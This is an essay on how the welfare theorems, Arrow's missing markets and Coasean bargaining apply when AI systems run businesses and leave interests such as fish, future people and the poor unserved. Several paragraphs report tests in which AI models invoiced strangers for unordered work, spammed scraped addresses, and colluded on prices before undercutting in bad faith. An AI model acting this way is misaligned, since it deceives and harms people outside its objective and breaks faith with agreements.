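# Welfare theorems, missing markets and Coasean bargaining when no AI system represents an interest

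## The question and the ideas it needs

Welfare economics is the study of whether an arrangement of production and trade serves the people who live under it. Its best-known result, the first fundamental theorem, is a precise version of Adam Smith's "invisible hand". It says that, under certain conditions, when people look after their own interests and trade at market prices, the outcome is one where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. A related idea, from an article the economist Ronald Coase published in 1960, deals with harms that prices leave out, such as smoke and noise. The parties can settle such a harm between themselves if bargaining is easy enough. Both ideas apply to parties who can trade or bargain. AI systems have begun to run businesses and negotiate for people, which raises the question of what happens to interests that none of these systems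 serves.

Suppose several dye works on a river sell to the same clothing makers. An AI system runs each one, and each owner has told the system to raise profit. The dye works draw clean water from the river and return it dirty. Filters would fix this, but they cost money, and a clothing maker cannot tell from the cloth whether the dyer used them. A system that installs filters has to charge more and loses the order. The fish and the people who will live beside the river in sixty years would benefit from filters, but they don't pay anyone.

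The real cases are smaller and cleaner than a dye works. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported that AI agents from the startup Andon Labs run a shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden. The co-founder says no human makes the decisions, though Andon Labs employs the shop staff. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, described a network of agents running three small digital businesses under an owner who still approves the main decisions. One business had more than doubled its monthly revenue, while another's was slightly lower than at purchase.

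Competition among such systems would be very good at conserving electricity, dye and labour, which all have prices, because a system that uses less of them earns more and its rivals have to follow. River water in this example has no price, so saving it earns nothing except by luck, as when a process that reuses hot water to save on heating also spares the fish. Customers might also start paying extra for cloth from a clean river, or a brewery downstream might buy a right to clean water and go to court over it. The river then does better, but only because somebody with money gains from its being clean, and only as far as the brewer's interest coincides with the fish's. The hard case is an *unrepresented interest*, meaning something that matters to someone, or matters in itself, but that no competing AI system and no owner of one gains by serving.

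### Terms

An *optimizer* is a system that selects actions by how well they score on an objective. A chess program that picks the move with the best winning chances is an optimizer, and a language model instructed to make money is roughly one too. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), a small test published by the startup Bottleneck Labs, each of seven models got $300, a computer and 72 hours to earn as much as it could. When one of them, Qwen 3.8, ran into limits on its outgoing email, it sent strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work they had not ordered. Its reasoning log shows that it considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was a legitimate sales action. None of the seven models earned any revenue, so the test is no evidence that harming strangers is profitable. It does show that an instruction to make money can be enough to lead a model to act against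 strangers whose interests the objective leaves out.

An *AI agent* searches, negotiates or buys for someone, called its *principal*. If an agent collects quotes from ten plumbers and books one, the householder is the principal. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues use "principal" for anyone who deploys an agent, whether a consumer, a firm or a platform. Much work on AI concerns agents that fail to do what their principals want. The river's problem is separate, because even a perfectly loyal system at the dye works would ignore the fish, as its owner does.

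An *endowment* is what a person owns before trade begins, including the ability to work. A dye worker's endowment might be only forty hours of labour a week. People trade from their endowments. A *competitive equilibrium* is a set of prices at which all markets clear when everyone makes their best choice at those prices. In the bread market, for instance, bakers want to sell exactly as many loaves as customers want to buy. An *externality* is an effect of one party's action on another that no price or agreement covers, such as dye that ruins the washing at a laundry downstream.

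Economists call an outcome *Pareto efficient* when no feasible change would make one of the people being counted better off without making another of them worse off. If one child has an apple, another has a banana, and each prefers the other's fruit, the outcome is inefficient until they swap.

A party has *standing* if it is on the list in that definition or, in law, if someone can claim its interest in court; a child has standing even though an adult must speak for it. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, a paper on how advanced AI affects the second welfare theorem, represents standing as a weight. An institution gives each party $i$ a weight $\mu(i)$ between 0 and 1, and Pareto comparisons include only parties with $\mu(i) > 0$. If the fish have a weight of zero, a change that kills all of them and saves one dyer a cent counts as an improvement, provided no counted person minds. The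 same change fails the test if the fish have any positive weight, because a counted party is now worse off. A weight of 0.01 is enough to rule it out, just as a weight of 1 would be.

Efficiency is also a narrower idea than it sounds. If one owner holds everything in the valley and wants all of it, the outcome is Pareto efficient, because any gift to the neighbours would take something from the owner. Most people would call it unfair. Fairness concerns who has how much, and a fair outcome can also be inefficient. A school that gives every child the same lunch and forbids swaps treats them equally, but prevents trades that would leave some children better off and none worse off. Whether an outcome is *good* also depends on whether the right parties are counted, and perhaps on things that matter even if nobody cares about them, as some people believe of a wild river. A valley whose residents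 trade efficiently and share equally could still have a dead river running through it. So even a proof that competing AI systems reach an efficient outcome would leave open whether the outcome is fair or good.

### Five groups, unrepresented for different reasons

*Dispersed bystanders who have money* are the most familiar group. Ten thousand households downstream put up with a river that smells a little. Together they would pay far more than the filters cost, but each household would gain too little to justify the trouble of finding the others, agreeing on a sum and holding the dyers to it. The same problem appeared on a smaller scale in the test by Bottleneck Labs, when another model, Grok 4.5, took 373 addresses from a public thread of job seekers and mailed them offers to rewrite their résumés. One recipient, by then getting about three messages a day, had to start a new public thread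 to find out whether anyone else was getting them. These people had money, legal standing and email but no easy way to act together, so anything that makes joint action easier would help them. Harms of this type are common where firms use AI to win customers or attention. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, note that the public typically bears the harm from deceptive marketing and disinformation, while the organisations deploying the models may have to answer for it only when a court finds them liable.

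*People without income* may have full legal standing and count in every economist's welfare calculation, but a market can still neglect their needs because sellers respond to offers of money. Someone who owns nothing and whose work nobody wants to buy can't make such offers. Income or ownership would help them, but easier bargaining does little for a person with nothing to bargain with. This group could grow. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that economies and states have stayed in line with human interests only because they depended on human participation, and that AI is likely to weaken that dependence. If this prediction is right, the forty hours of labour in the dye worker's endowment could lose most of their value even though the worker still has them.

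*Future people* cannot trade today. Even those who will be rich cannot send money back to pay a dye works to stop fouling their river. People alive today do look after them to some extent. Parents save, and a forest's owner has a reason to keep it standing if a later buyer will pay for the trees. But the living decide how much they do, and nobody can sell an unowned river later, so nobody has the forest owner's reason to protect it. Future people lack someone in the present with both the duty and the means to act for them.

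*Animals* are already here, and the dirty water reaches them directly, but they cannot own property, sign contracts or make offers. People can pay on their behalf, as anglers do when they buy fishing rights and keep a stretch of river clean. The price then reflects the anglers' desire for fish to catch, which only partly overlaps with what is good for the fish. Money and easy bargaining help animals only through a human or institution that takes their side, or through a law that limits what anyone may do to them.

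*AI systems that might have welfare of their own* may become the best bargainers in the economy, but they bargain only on behalf of others. Perrier's first *Post-AGI Economies* paper (2026), on the first welfare theorem, sorts AI systems into four roles. A tool has no welfare. A delegate chooses on behalf of a principal, and its own welfare does not enter the comparison. An agent, in Perrier's narrower use of the word, counts because it acts as a self-directed decision-maker in the economy. A welfare subject counts on other grounds, such as being sentient, whatever it does in the economy. Skill at trading does not determine which role a system belongs in, and Perrier does not claim that any current system is conscious. People mostly agree that the other groups have interests and ask how to serve them, but for these AI systems somebody has to decide whether an interest exists before any market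 opens.

The groups overlap, of course. Most of the fish that the dye works will ever affect have not hatched yet.

### The four conditions

Economists' case for leaving such matters to self-interested parties rests on four conditions:

1. Complete markets: people can trade everything that anyone cares about, for every date and every turn of events.
2. No externalities: every effect that one party's action has on another goes through a price or an agreement.
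3. Price-taking: every buyer and seller acts as if their own trades could not move the price.
4. Cheap bargaining between rights-holders: where a harm has no price, the law settles who must pay whom, and the parties can find each other, negotiate and enforce a deal at little cost.

The first welfare theorem assumes complete markets, no externalities and price-taking. Coase's argument assumes that bargaining costs are low, which matters most where an externality violates the theorem's conditions.

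Price-taking differs somewhat from the other conditions because it concerns how the traders treat one another. The dye works could all be price-takers and still kill the river. AI traders won't necessarily be price-takers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) described a simulated year in which three leading models ran competing vending machines and could email each other. They began to coordinate prices. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. This benefited the simulated customers, though it was bad faith towards the model's rivals.

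Complete markets and bargaining with low transaction costs both require another party to the deal. A market in clean water for 2090 needs a buyer from 2090, and a bargain over fish needs a party who holds the fish's rights and can agree to terms.

### How the question reached AI

Two groups of writers applied these ideas to AI at about the same time, one starting from the welfare theorems and the other from Coase. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, asked what happens to the theorems when the traders are artificial, and Perrier's two papers then set out extra conditions the theorems would need. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (Krier, 2025) proposed that if high bargaining costs are what stops people from settling harms privately, and AI agents can bargain at almost no cost, then agents might settle those harms. The idea soon moved towards policy, and in February 2026 Obadia's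 programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA described AI as already "collapsing" the costs of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements. Shahidi and colleagues also expect large savings, but they warn that the overall result may still be poor where agents impose externalities on each other, even if each user was right to adopt one.

A darker version of the question concerns AI competition in general. The *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, from December 2025, discusses a fear from Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" that if AI systems multiply fast and compete hard enough, any value that does not help its holder win will disappear. On that view, the filters at the dye works would be lost first, and much else would be lost later.

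*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) makes a hopeful argument from competition that does not require any single AI provider to share a user's values. For a well-specified task, it assumes only that some weighted average of the providers' objectives comes close to what the user wants (technically, that the user's utility function lies approximately in the convex hull of the providers' utility functions). If one provider gives too much weight to speed and another too much to caution, a user who wants something in between satisfies the assumption, and a more varied market makes it easier to satisfy. But if she cares a great deal about the river and every provider's objective gives it zero weight, every weighted average gives it zero weight too. No mix of the providers' objectives then comes close to her values, and adding more providers of the same sort would not change that.

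## What the welfare theorems prove, and for whom

The welfare theorems, like the argument about competing AI providers, can leave out the river, but the omission is harder to notice because it is in the definitions. *Valuation equilibrium and Pareto optimum* (Debreu, 2013; first published in 1954) defines a Pareto optimum in terms of consumers alone, and an equilibrium in terms of consumers and producers. A consumer is someone who chooses what to buy within a budget, so neither definition covers the fish.

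### The first theorem and its proof

The first theorem says that if every consumer would always like a little more of something, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. Earlier economists had argued for this by comparing the slopes of curves, a method that can fail when someone consumes none of some good. Kenneth Arrow gave a proof in 1951 that covers this case. Gérard Debreu's *Theory of Value* (1959) set out the general version, and textbooks still follow their approach.

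In a two-person example, A owns 4 metres of cloth and B owns 4 loaves of bread. Each person's utility, a number that is higher for bundles of goods the person likes better, is $\sqrt{cb}$, where $c$ is metres of cloth and $b$ is loaves of bread. Both start with a utility of zero because each lacks one of the goods. Suppose a metre and a loaf each cost 1, so each person has 4 to spend. With this utility function, it is always best to spend half on each good, so each ends with 2 metres and 2 loaves, written (2, 2), and a utility of 2. Together they want 4 metres and 4 loaves, which is exactly what there is, so these prices are an equilibrium.

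Suppose another way of dividing the goods would leave at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The proof shows that this division would require more goods than exist.

Anyone who would be better off must get a bundle that costs more at the equilibrium prices than their old one, or they would have bought it already. If $p$ stands for the prices, $x_i^*$ for person $i$'s equilibrium bundle and $x_i'$ for the proposed one, then $p \cdot x_i' > p \cdot x_i^*$. In the example, A or B prefers a bundle to (2, 2) only if its cloth times its bread comes to more than 4. Two positive numbers whose product is more than 4 add up to more than 4, so the bundle costs more than the 4 that each has to spend.

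Most of the theorem's conditions enter at this step:

- *Price-taking.* If A holds back cloth to keep its price high, A is passing up bundles that would be better and affordable at that price, and the inequality no longer follows.
- *Complete markets.* The better bundle has to be on sale. If A would happily give up a loaf for a clean river in thirty years, but nobody sells one, A may be missing something that A could easily have afforded.
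- *No externalities.* A's welfare has to depend on A's own bundle alone. If smoke from B's oven bothers A, a proposal that moves the oven can make A better off while A's bundle costs the same as before.

For people whom the proposal leaves exactly as well off, the new bundle must cost at least as much as the old one, so $p \cdot x_i' \geq p \cdot x_i^*$. If it cost less, its owner would have money left over and could buy a slightly different bundle that they liked better. This step uses the assumption that people always want a little more, which economists call *local nonsatiation*.

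Adding everyone up gives

$$\sum_i p \cdot x_i' > \sum_i p \cdot x_i^*.$$

The proposed bundles are worth more in total than the equilibrium bundles. But the equilibrium bundles already contain all the goods in the economy, worth 8 in the example, so nobody could carry out the proposal.

If firms turn some goods into others, the proof also relies on each firm having picked the plan that earns the most at these prices, so that no other feasible set of plans would yield goods worth more. This assumes that firms are price-takers too, and that one firm's plan does not damage another's output. For example, a dye works and a laundry can each earn as much as possible, given what the other does, and still produce less together than they could. The totals also have to be finite, which is not guaranteed in an economy with no last generation.

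### Someone with nothing, and someone off the list

If we add C, who has the same tastes as A and B but owns nothing, C can't buy anything at any price, so A and B trade exactly as before. The result is still efficient, even with C on the list. A and B each need goods worth at least 4 to have a utility of 2, which uses up all 8, so giving C anything would leave A or B worse off.

An equal split, with 1⅓ metres and 1⅓ loaves for each, is also efficient, so the Pareto criterion doesn't rank either outcome above the other. Adding up utilities doesn't help, since they come to 4 either way, and it's doubtful that adding one person's utility to another's makes sense. Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) explains that economists had turned to the Pareto criterion because of the problem of comparing utility between people. Arrow agreed with Abram Bergson, Oskar Lange and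 Paul Samuelson that the criterion cannot serve as a guide to social policy.

The theorem also doesn't show that an equilibrium exists. Arrow and Debreu proved this in 1954, in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, and their first result assumes that everyone starts with some of every good. A and B don't meet that assumption either, since each starts with only one good, but they still reach an equilibrium, so the assumption is stronger than this example needs. It does rule out a budget of zero, which is C's difficulty. Efficiency doesn't settle whether C can stay alive on a bundle of (0, 0).

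D lives downstream from the place where A and B wash their cloth, owns nothing, buys nothing and is not on the list, so D's welfare appears in none of the sums. Suppose each metre they wash reduces D's welfare by ten units, or by ten thousand. In either case, A and B still end up with (2, 2), the prices stay the same, and the theorem still implies that the outcome is efficient for A, B and C.

Adding D to the list does not extend the theorem to D. Suppose A and B can wash their cloth in the river or in a tank, and don't mind which. If they use the river, the outcome is efficient when only A, B and C count, but inefficient when D counts too, because switching to the tank would help D without making anyone worse off. The proof fails at its first step, which requires that a state someone prefers would cost them more. D's bundle is empty before and after the switch, so the better state costs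 D the same as the worse one.

Now suppose A and B must each give up a crumb of bread to use the tank. With D still on the list, washing in the river is Pareto efficient again, because D has nothing to give them in return. Washing in the tank is also efficient, because moving back to the river would hurt D. Standing therefore lets D veto new harm, but under the Pareto test it does not undo an existing harm unless that can be done without making anyone else worse off. This seriously limits what standing can do for the fish, since filters cost money.

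### The second theorem, and who makes the transfers

The second theorem is the converse. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, a competitive market will reach any Pareto-efficient outcome, including a fair one, if someone first redistributes the endowments in the right way.

To reach the equal split, take 1⅓ metres of cloth from A and 1⅓ loaves from B, and give both to C. A now has 2⅔ metres, B has 2⅔ loaves, and at equal prices each of the three has wealth of 2⅔. Everyone's best choice is 1⅓ metres and 1⅓ loaves. C already holds that bundle, and A and B reach it by trading, without anyone having to fix a price or tell them what to consume.

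One of the stronger assumptions is *convexity*. For tastes, it means that a person who is indifferent between two bundles likes any mixture of them at least as well. Suppose there are only A and B, and A's tastes change so that A's utility is the larger of A's two amounts and the smaller amount adds nothing. Giving A 2 metres and no bread, and B the other 2 metres and all 4 loaves, is efficient. But B, who has twice as many loaves as metres, values a metre at two loaves, so B will want to trade unless a metre costs twice as much as a loaf. At those prices A can swap 2 metres for 4 loaves and be twice as well off, so no prices keep both of them at this allocation.

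The problem shrinks in a large enough crowd, because half the painters can choose one colour and half the other. Perrier proves a version of this for a population in which no single member can affect the total. The result is less reassuring if a few very large firms dominate the economy.

Production has to be convex as well, which rules out costs that keep falling as a firm grows. Hadfield and Koh describe how AI might cause costs to fall this way. Agents generate training data as they work, the data improve the agents, and the firm with the most agents gains a growing advantage. Such a firm probably wouldn't remain a price-taker for long, in which case the first theorem wouldn't apply either.

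The transfers are the bigger difficulty for C. The theorem takes them as given, but nobody in the example has a reason to make them. They would reduce A's and B's utility from 2 to 1⅓ each, and C can offer nothing in return. An AI agent that served A loyally would advise A against making the transfer. A might make it out of kindness, but then A's welfare would depend on C's bundle as well as A's own. That is an externality, and the first step of the proof would no longer hold for A.

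So the transfers have to come from someone with power over A's and B's property and a reason to care about C, usually a government. It also has to set the transfers so that A and B can't change them by acting differently. If it takes a third of whatever A sells, A will sell less. Taking a third of the cloth A owns avoids this problem, but requires knowing how much cloth A owns. Endowments are much harder to measure when they are talents or, in an economy of AI systems, models whose abilities their owners would rather not disclose.

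### When an AI agent does the shopping

Both theorems assume that people make their own best choices. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI shoppers bring markets closer to the theorems' ideal in one respect, because they make it easier to search and compare prices. But nobody can spell out all their preferences to an agent, so what it buys will differ somewhat from what its principal would have chosen. The principal then gets a worse bundle than they could have had at the same prices. The agent's mistakes also affect demand, so prices can stop reflecting what people want.

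According to Hadfield and Koh, the agents' mistakes don't distort prices if each buyer is small relative to the market and the mistakes are independent and average to zero. Suppose 10,000 households each have an agent that typically buys about one loaf too many or too few. If the errors are independent, the average error is typically around a hundredth of a loaf, and the price of bread hardly moves. If all the households use one model that buys a fifth of a loaf too many, the average error is a fifth of a loaf, and adding households doesn't shrink it.

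Correct prices aren't enough for efficiency, though. In the earlier example, suppose A's agent buys (3, 1) while B's buys (1, 3). The errors cancel, so both markets clear with a metre and a loaf still costing 1 each. But each person's utility is $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73, and it would be 2 if they swapped a metre for a loaf. The first step of the proof fails because each agent could have bought a better bundle at the same cost.

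A shared bias has a different effect. Suppose both agents spend three quarters of their principal's money on cloth. The markets now clear only when a metre of cloth costs three times as much as a loaf. A's cloth is worth more, so A ends with (3, 3) and B with (1, 1). This is Pareto efficient, since neither can gain except at the other's expense, but the bias has moved half of B's utility to A. If weavers and bakers could respond to the prices, they would also waste resources by making too much cloth. A would have a reason to pay whoever trains the shopping agents, and manipulation by a third party is one of the failures Hadfield and Koh have in mind.

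Agents' errors can leave consumers better off overall. In a model by Dai and Koh, cited by Hadfield and Koh, the gap between what people want and what their agents choose lowers market prices, and the savings can outweigh the losses from the errors.

The worrying errors for the river are the ones that many agents share. A household may care about the river but not think to mention it when asking its agent for cheap shirts. Ten thousand agents looking for the lowest price would then probably all leave the river out, and no opposite error would cancel the omission.

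### Perrier's restatement of the first theorem

Imperfect shopping agents are one of several complications that Perrier builds into the first theorem. In this version, a counted party's welfare depends on its ordinary goods, on its rights, and on the public rules that everyone lives under, such as laws on liability. The theorem then has seven conditions:

1. Someone settles who counts before trade begins, either directly or through a fixed procedure.
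2. For every right that matters to a counted party, either the market prices it, an institution assigns it, or a public rule protects it.
3. Every AI delegate has the same objective as its principal's welfare, or else a priced charge for the difference steers it back to choices the principal would have made.
4. Nobody can manipulate a counted party's beliefs, preferences or autonomy without paying compensation or answering to a rule.
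5. Every exchange carries a price for where the product came from, its quality, who is liable for it, and how well any AI system involved is aligned.
6. Everyone takes prices as given, and every counted party makes its best choice within its budget.
7. Every counted party's welfare varies continuously with what it has, and it would always like a little more of something it can buy.

If all seven hold, an equilibrium is efficient for the counted parties. The proof is the one above, applied to a longer list of goods that includes tradable rights. The result reduces to the classical theorem if all AI systems are mere tools, rights don't vary, and buyers can verify everything.

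The dye works can illustrate the fifth condition. Suppose shirts carry a label that says the dyer used filters, and customers pay more for it. Then AI systems learn to produce convincing certificates for dyers who have no filters. Both kinds of shirt sell at one price, and an honest dyer can no longer recover the cost of filters. Perrier gives a general example in which real and fraudulent goods end up with the same label and price, and notes that this is an old problem of hidden quality in a new setting.

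Perrier grants that most of the new conditions are familiar market failures, but argues that AI makes them so much more common that economists have to state them openly. That seems right, and it's useful to have the conditions in one place. It is less clear that the theorem helps an unrepresented interest, so I will apply it to the case of the fish.

The fish could in principle be added to the list of welfare subjects. Perrier's main concern is AI systems, but the category is open to other non-human beings too. The theorem requires only that someone has decided who is on the list, and it doesn't imply that the fish should be.

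Each fish must also make its best choice within a budget, and strictly speaking it can. A fish with a budget of zero has only one option, as C does, and we can suppose it would like more of something for sale, such as fish food. So the theorem can apply to the fish, and whether it covers everything they care about depends on the second condition.

That condition is weaker than it looks. The efficiency test in Perrier's theorem holds assigned and protected rights at whatever level the institutions have set. If the law entitles the fish to water that is barely short of lethal, the test excludes every alternative with cleaner water. The outcome still counts as efficient, because the fish are on the list and an institution has assigned their right. Perrier acknowledges that an outcome that is efficient under one set of institutions may be worse than what another set would allow.

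The alternative is to price the rules themselves. Each party would face its own price for a cleaner river, called a *Lindahl price*, set so that all parties want the same level of cleanliness. But the fish would also have to pay a price, and they have no money.

In Perrier's model, an AI delegate could act for the fish only if the fish are already on the list, because every delegate must have a counted principal. The delegate's costs also come out of its principal's budget, and the fish's budget is zero, so someone else would first have to give them an endowment.

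So for the fish, the restated theorem lists what other people must already have done. Perrier fairly describes it as partly a diagnostic, meaning that you can locate the problem by finding which condition fails. But when a condition fails, the theorem only stops guaranteeing efficiency, and the outcome might still be efficient.

### Perrier's restatement of the second theorem

In the companion paper, Perrier asks when prices, transfers and an assignment of rights can together bring about a chosen efficient outcome in an economy with superintelligent AI. The paper again gives seven conditions, but this time they are necessary, at least for the standard method of proof, which relies on finding prices that separate what is feasible from what everyone would prefer. Other methods might need less.

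The first condition is a weaker form of convexity. The second is that the list of who counts stays fixed or is generated by a stable procedure. AI systems make this condition harder to meet. If a system that counts makes a thousand copies of itself after the government has calculated the transfers, someone has to decide whether the copies count too. Perrier therefore also requires that rules or prices cover copying, merging and self-modification wherever they would affect the outcome.

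A further condition applies when an AI system's choices fit one set of preferences in one context and a different set in another. Perrier calls this *preference superposition* and offers it as a hypothesis about advanced AI. An institution has to specify which set of preferences defines the system's welfare, and that definition can't vary with context in a way that changes what the system would choose from its budget.

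Preferences can also change between the transfers and trade. Suppose the government gives C 1⅓ metres and 1⅓ loaves, expecting C to keep them. Before the market opens, a seller's AI system persuades C that bread is worthless, and C then trades most of it away. The transfers went through as planned, but C does not end up with the planned bundle, and the seller is partly responsible for C's new preferences. Perrier's condition forbids unpriced and ungoverned manipulation between transfers and trade. It allows ordinary learning, and any change of mind that would not lead C to prefer another affordable bundle.

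The condition on verification is probably the hardest to meet. Whoever oversees the economy must be able to tell the intended outcome from one that merely looks like it. Yet Perrier defines a superintelligent economy as one where at least one AI system substantially exceeds the institutions' capacity on some task of verification, response or enforcement. Such an economy could still meet the condition if the system is ahead only on tasks that don't affect this outcome, but that would take some luck.

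The remaining condition bears most directly on the river. Perrier calls a right *non-fungible* if no amount of goods, given or taken away, would leave its holder exactly as well off after the right changes. If an efficient outcome depends on such a right, prices and transfers can't achieve that outcome unless an institution grants or protects the right directly. This weakens part of the classical theorem's appeal, which was that governments could address fairness by changing who starts with what and leave the rest to the market. Some cloth and bread would fully compensate C, but no quantity of fish food makes up for water without oxygen, so someone with authority over the river has to decide how clean it will be.

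## Externalities as missing markets

One way to decide how clean the river will be is to put a price on dirtying it. Arrow worked out what this would involve in *The Organization of Economic Activity* (1969) by treating each effect that one person has on another as a separate commodity. An externality is then a commodity without a market. Berta (2016) traces general equilibrium theory's use of this definition to Arrow's paper.

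Suppose B burns wood to bake, and the smoke bothers A. Ordinary accounts have one good here, B's firewood. Arrow's accounts have two, B's fire as it affects B and B's fire as it affects A, and B always produces them in equal amounts. Each has its own price. If a log costs 5 and B has to pay A 1 for the smoke, B will keep burning logs only while another log is worth at least 6 to B. In general, let $p_{jik}$ be the price of the effect on person $j$ of person $i$'s use of good $k$, and let $P_k$ be the price of the good itself. At an efficient outcome,

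$$\sum_j p_{jik} = P_k.$$

For the log, the effect on B has a price of 6 and the effect on A has a price of −1, for a total of 5.

Once all these commodities have prices, A's welfare again depends only on A's own bundle, and the proof of the first theorem works as before. The problem is that $n$ people and $m$ goods require $n^2m$ markets, so a town of 10,000 people who use 100 goods would need ten billion.

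### The dye works with and without a price

For example, an AI system might run a dye works upstream of a laundry and choose the dye works' level of activity, $q$. The profit is $12q - q^2$, so each extra unit earns less than the one before. Each unit costs the laundry 4 in spoiled washing.

If dirtying the water is free, the system maximizes $12q - q^2$ and chooses $q = 6$. The profit is 36 and the harm is 24, so the two businesses together have a net gain of 12.

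Now suppose the dye works must pay the laundry 4 for each unit. The system maximizes $12q - q^2 - 4q$ and chooses $q = 4$. Its profit before the charge is 32 and the harm is 16, so the net gain is 16, the highest possible at any level of activity. The system has the same objective as before and needs no concern for the laundry, because the price contains all the information about the laundry that matters for this decision.

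Without the price, a better optimizer can make things worse. A human manager who stopped at 5 out of habit would earn 35 and cause harm of 20, for a net gain of 15. If the owner replaces the manager with a system that finds the exact maximum, profit rises by 1 and the net gain falls by 3.

The figure of 4 came from the laundry's accounts. If the harm falls on fish instead, the system still chooses 6, but there are no accounts to consult and nobody to receive the payment. Arrow gives three reasons why a market might not exist. It may be impossible to exclude people who don't pay, the parties may lack information they need, or the most that any buyer would offer may be less than the least that any seller would accept. Arrow notes that the third reason is not by itself a sign of inefficiency, since nobody needs a market in something that costs more than it is worth to anyone. But fish can't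 make offers, so this test gives the same result whether the fish in a river are suffocating or the river's condition matters to nobody.

Some people do care about the fish, and Arrow's scheme could in principle include their concern. If dead fish upset an angler, or someone in another country who has never seen the river, the dye works' effect on that person is one more commodity. Arrow was unsure how far to take this. Someone who spends money campaigning against other people's private conduct evidently cares about it too, and Arrow asked whether such preferences should count in policy or infringe on individual freedom. Either way, as with fishing rights, the price would reflect what people want and not the fish's own interest.

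### One buyer and one seller

The laundry has money and legal standing, but even its market wouldn't work as the first theorem requires, because the commodity "dye works' activity as it affects the laundry" has only one buyer and one seller. A baker who charges too much loses customers to other bakers, but neither the laundry nor the dye works has a competitor in this market, so nothing pushes the price towards 4.

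Suppose the laundry owns the right to clean water and sets a price $p$ per unit. The dye works then buys $6 - p/2$ units, and the laundry does best by charging 8.

| Price per unit | Activity | Profit before the charge | Harm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 8 | 2 | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The two businesses together gain no more than they did without a market, although there is now too little dyeing instead of too much. If the dye works could set the price, it would offer slightly above 4 and buy 4 units. That outcome is efficient, but the dye works gets nearly all the gain. The two businesses could also bargain over price and quantity together, as Coase had in mind.

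Arrow thought the small number of buyers and sellers was the main problem even with the lighthouse, the standard example of a service that nobody can charge for. If only one ship is ever in range and the keeper knows when it is coming, the keeper can switch off the light unless the ship has paid, so exclusion is easy. But there is only one buyer and one seller, and if bargaining would use up a lot of resources, it may be most efficient to leave the light on for free.

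Pollution also raises a problem of exclusion. A market in clean water for each household downstream would require the dye works to supply clean water to a household that pays and dirty water to its neighbour, which it cannot do because the same river runs past both. Each household can therefore wait for the others to pay, and AI agents that make negotiation cheaper would not make it possible to exclude those who don't.

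### A seller with nothing left to lose

A further problem is that a market in pollution rights may have no equilibrium even if everyone takes prices as given, as Starrett (1972) found in *Fundamental nonconvexities in the theory of externalities*. Murty (2006), in *Externalities and Fundamental Nonconvexities*, sets out the crucial step in the argument, which depends on the victim's ability to shut down.

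Suppose the laundry earns 40 when the water is clean and loses 4 for each unit of dyeing. At 10 units it earns nothing, so it closes, and further pollution can't hurt it. If it can sell rights to pollute at a price of 1, selling 1,000 rights brings in 1,000 and loses it only 40, and each further right adds 1 to its profit. At any positive price the laundry wants to close and sell rights without limit, but the dye works never wants more than 6. At a price of zero the laundry sells none and the dye works wants 6, so no price makes the two amounts equal.

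No market price leads to the good outcome at $q = 4$, where the dye works earns 32 and the laundry 24, for a total of 56. This doesn't contradict the first theorem, which guarantees only that an equilibrium is efficient if one exists. Convexity fails here because the laundry can sell no rights and earn 40 from washing, or sell 20 rights and earn nothing from washing, but it can't choose the point halfway between, selling 10 rights and earning 20 from washing.

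An obvious objection is that nobody can dump 1,000 units of dye in a small river. Boyd and Conley (1997), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in Arrovian markets and a Coasian solution*, argue that the failure comes from how Starrett structured the markets, not from externalities as such. They treat the river's capacity to absorb waste as a limited resource that people own and trade. In the example, if only 8 rights exist, the laundry is willing to sell 4 of them at a price of 4, and the market clears. But 12 rights would be too many, because the laundry would rather sell them all for 48 and close.

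Murty accepts this argument for resources with a fixed capacity, such as a body of water, but finds that Starrett's problem remains for pollutants whose stock can keep growing, such as greenhouse gases. *Externality, Convexity and Institutions* takes the opposite view, that harmful externalities have no special connection with nonconvexity. The disagreement is partly about what people would be trading, and for a river Boyd and Conley seem to have the stronger argument. But somebody still has to choose the number of rights. Crone (1983), in *Transferable Discharge Permits and the Control of Stationary Source Air Pollution*, gives an example in which victims may trade permits too, but the amount of pollution depends on how many permits the authorities issue and may not be the best amount.

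Severe enough harms can make prices on harm unreliable, a general point that Murty credits to William Baumol and David Bradford. Suppose the laundry earns 30 in clean water and loses 10 per unit, so that it closes at 3 units. If the dye works pays for the harm of one more unit, it stops at 1 unit, and the two businesses together earn 31. But if the laundry has already closed, one more unit does no harm, the price is zero, and the dye works goes to 6 units and earns 36. Either situation can persist once established, and the price alone isn't enough to determine which is better.

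In this case closing the laundry happens to be the better outcome, but the same arithmetic works out badly for fish. Once all the fish in the river are dead, another unit of dye does them no further harm, so a price that tracks the harm from the next unit falls to zero.

### A separate price for everyone

When several parties share the same water, Arrow's prices become the Lindahl prices mentioned earlier with the fish, named after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl. Suppose a laundry and a brewery can pay for river filters that cost 6 an hour to run. When the filters already run for $h$ hours a day, an extra hour is worth $8 - h$ to the laundry and $4 - h$ to the brewery. The efficient number of hours is 3, because an extra hour is then worth 5 to the laundry and 1 to the brewery, which together equal the hourly cost of 6.

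If they split the cost equally, at 3 an hour each, the laundry wants 5 hours and the brewery wants 1. At Lindahl prices of 5 for the laundry and 1 for the brewery, both want 3 hours, and their payments cover the cost.

To set these prices, someone needs to know what the water is worth to each of them, and the brewery has a reason to lie. If it tells the truth, its benefit is 7.5 and it pays 3, so it gains 4.5. If it claims not to care about the water, the filters run for only 2 hours and the laundry pays the whole cost. The brewery's benefit is then 6 and it pays nothing, so it gains 6. The laundry's gain falls from 4.5 to 2, and the total from 9 to 8.

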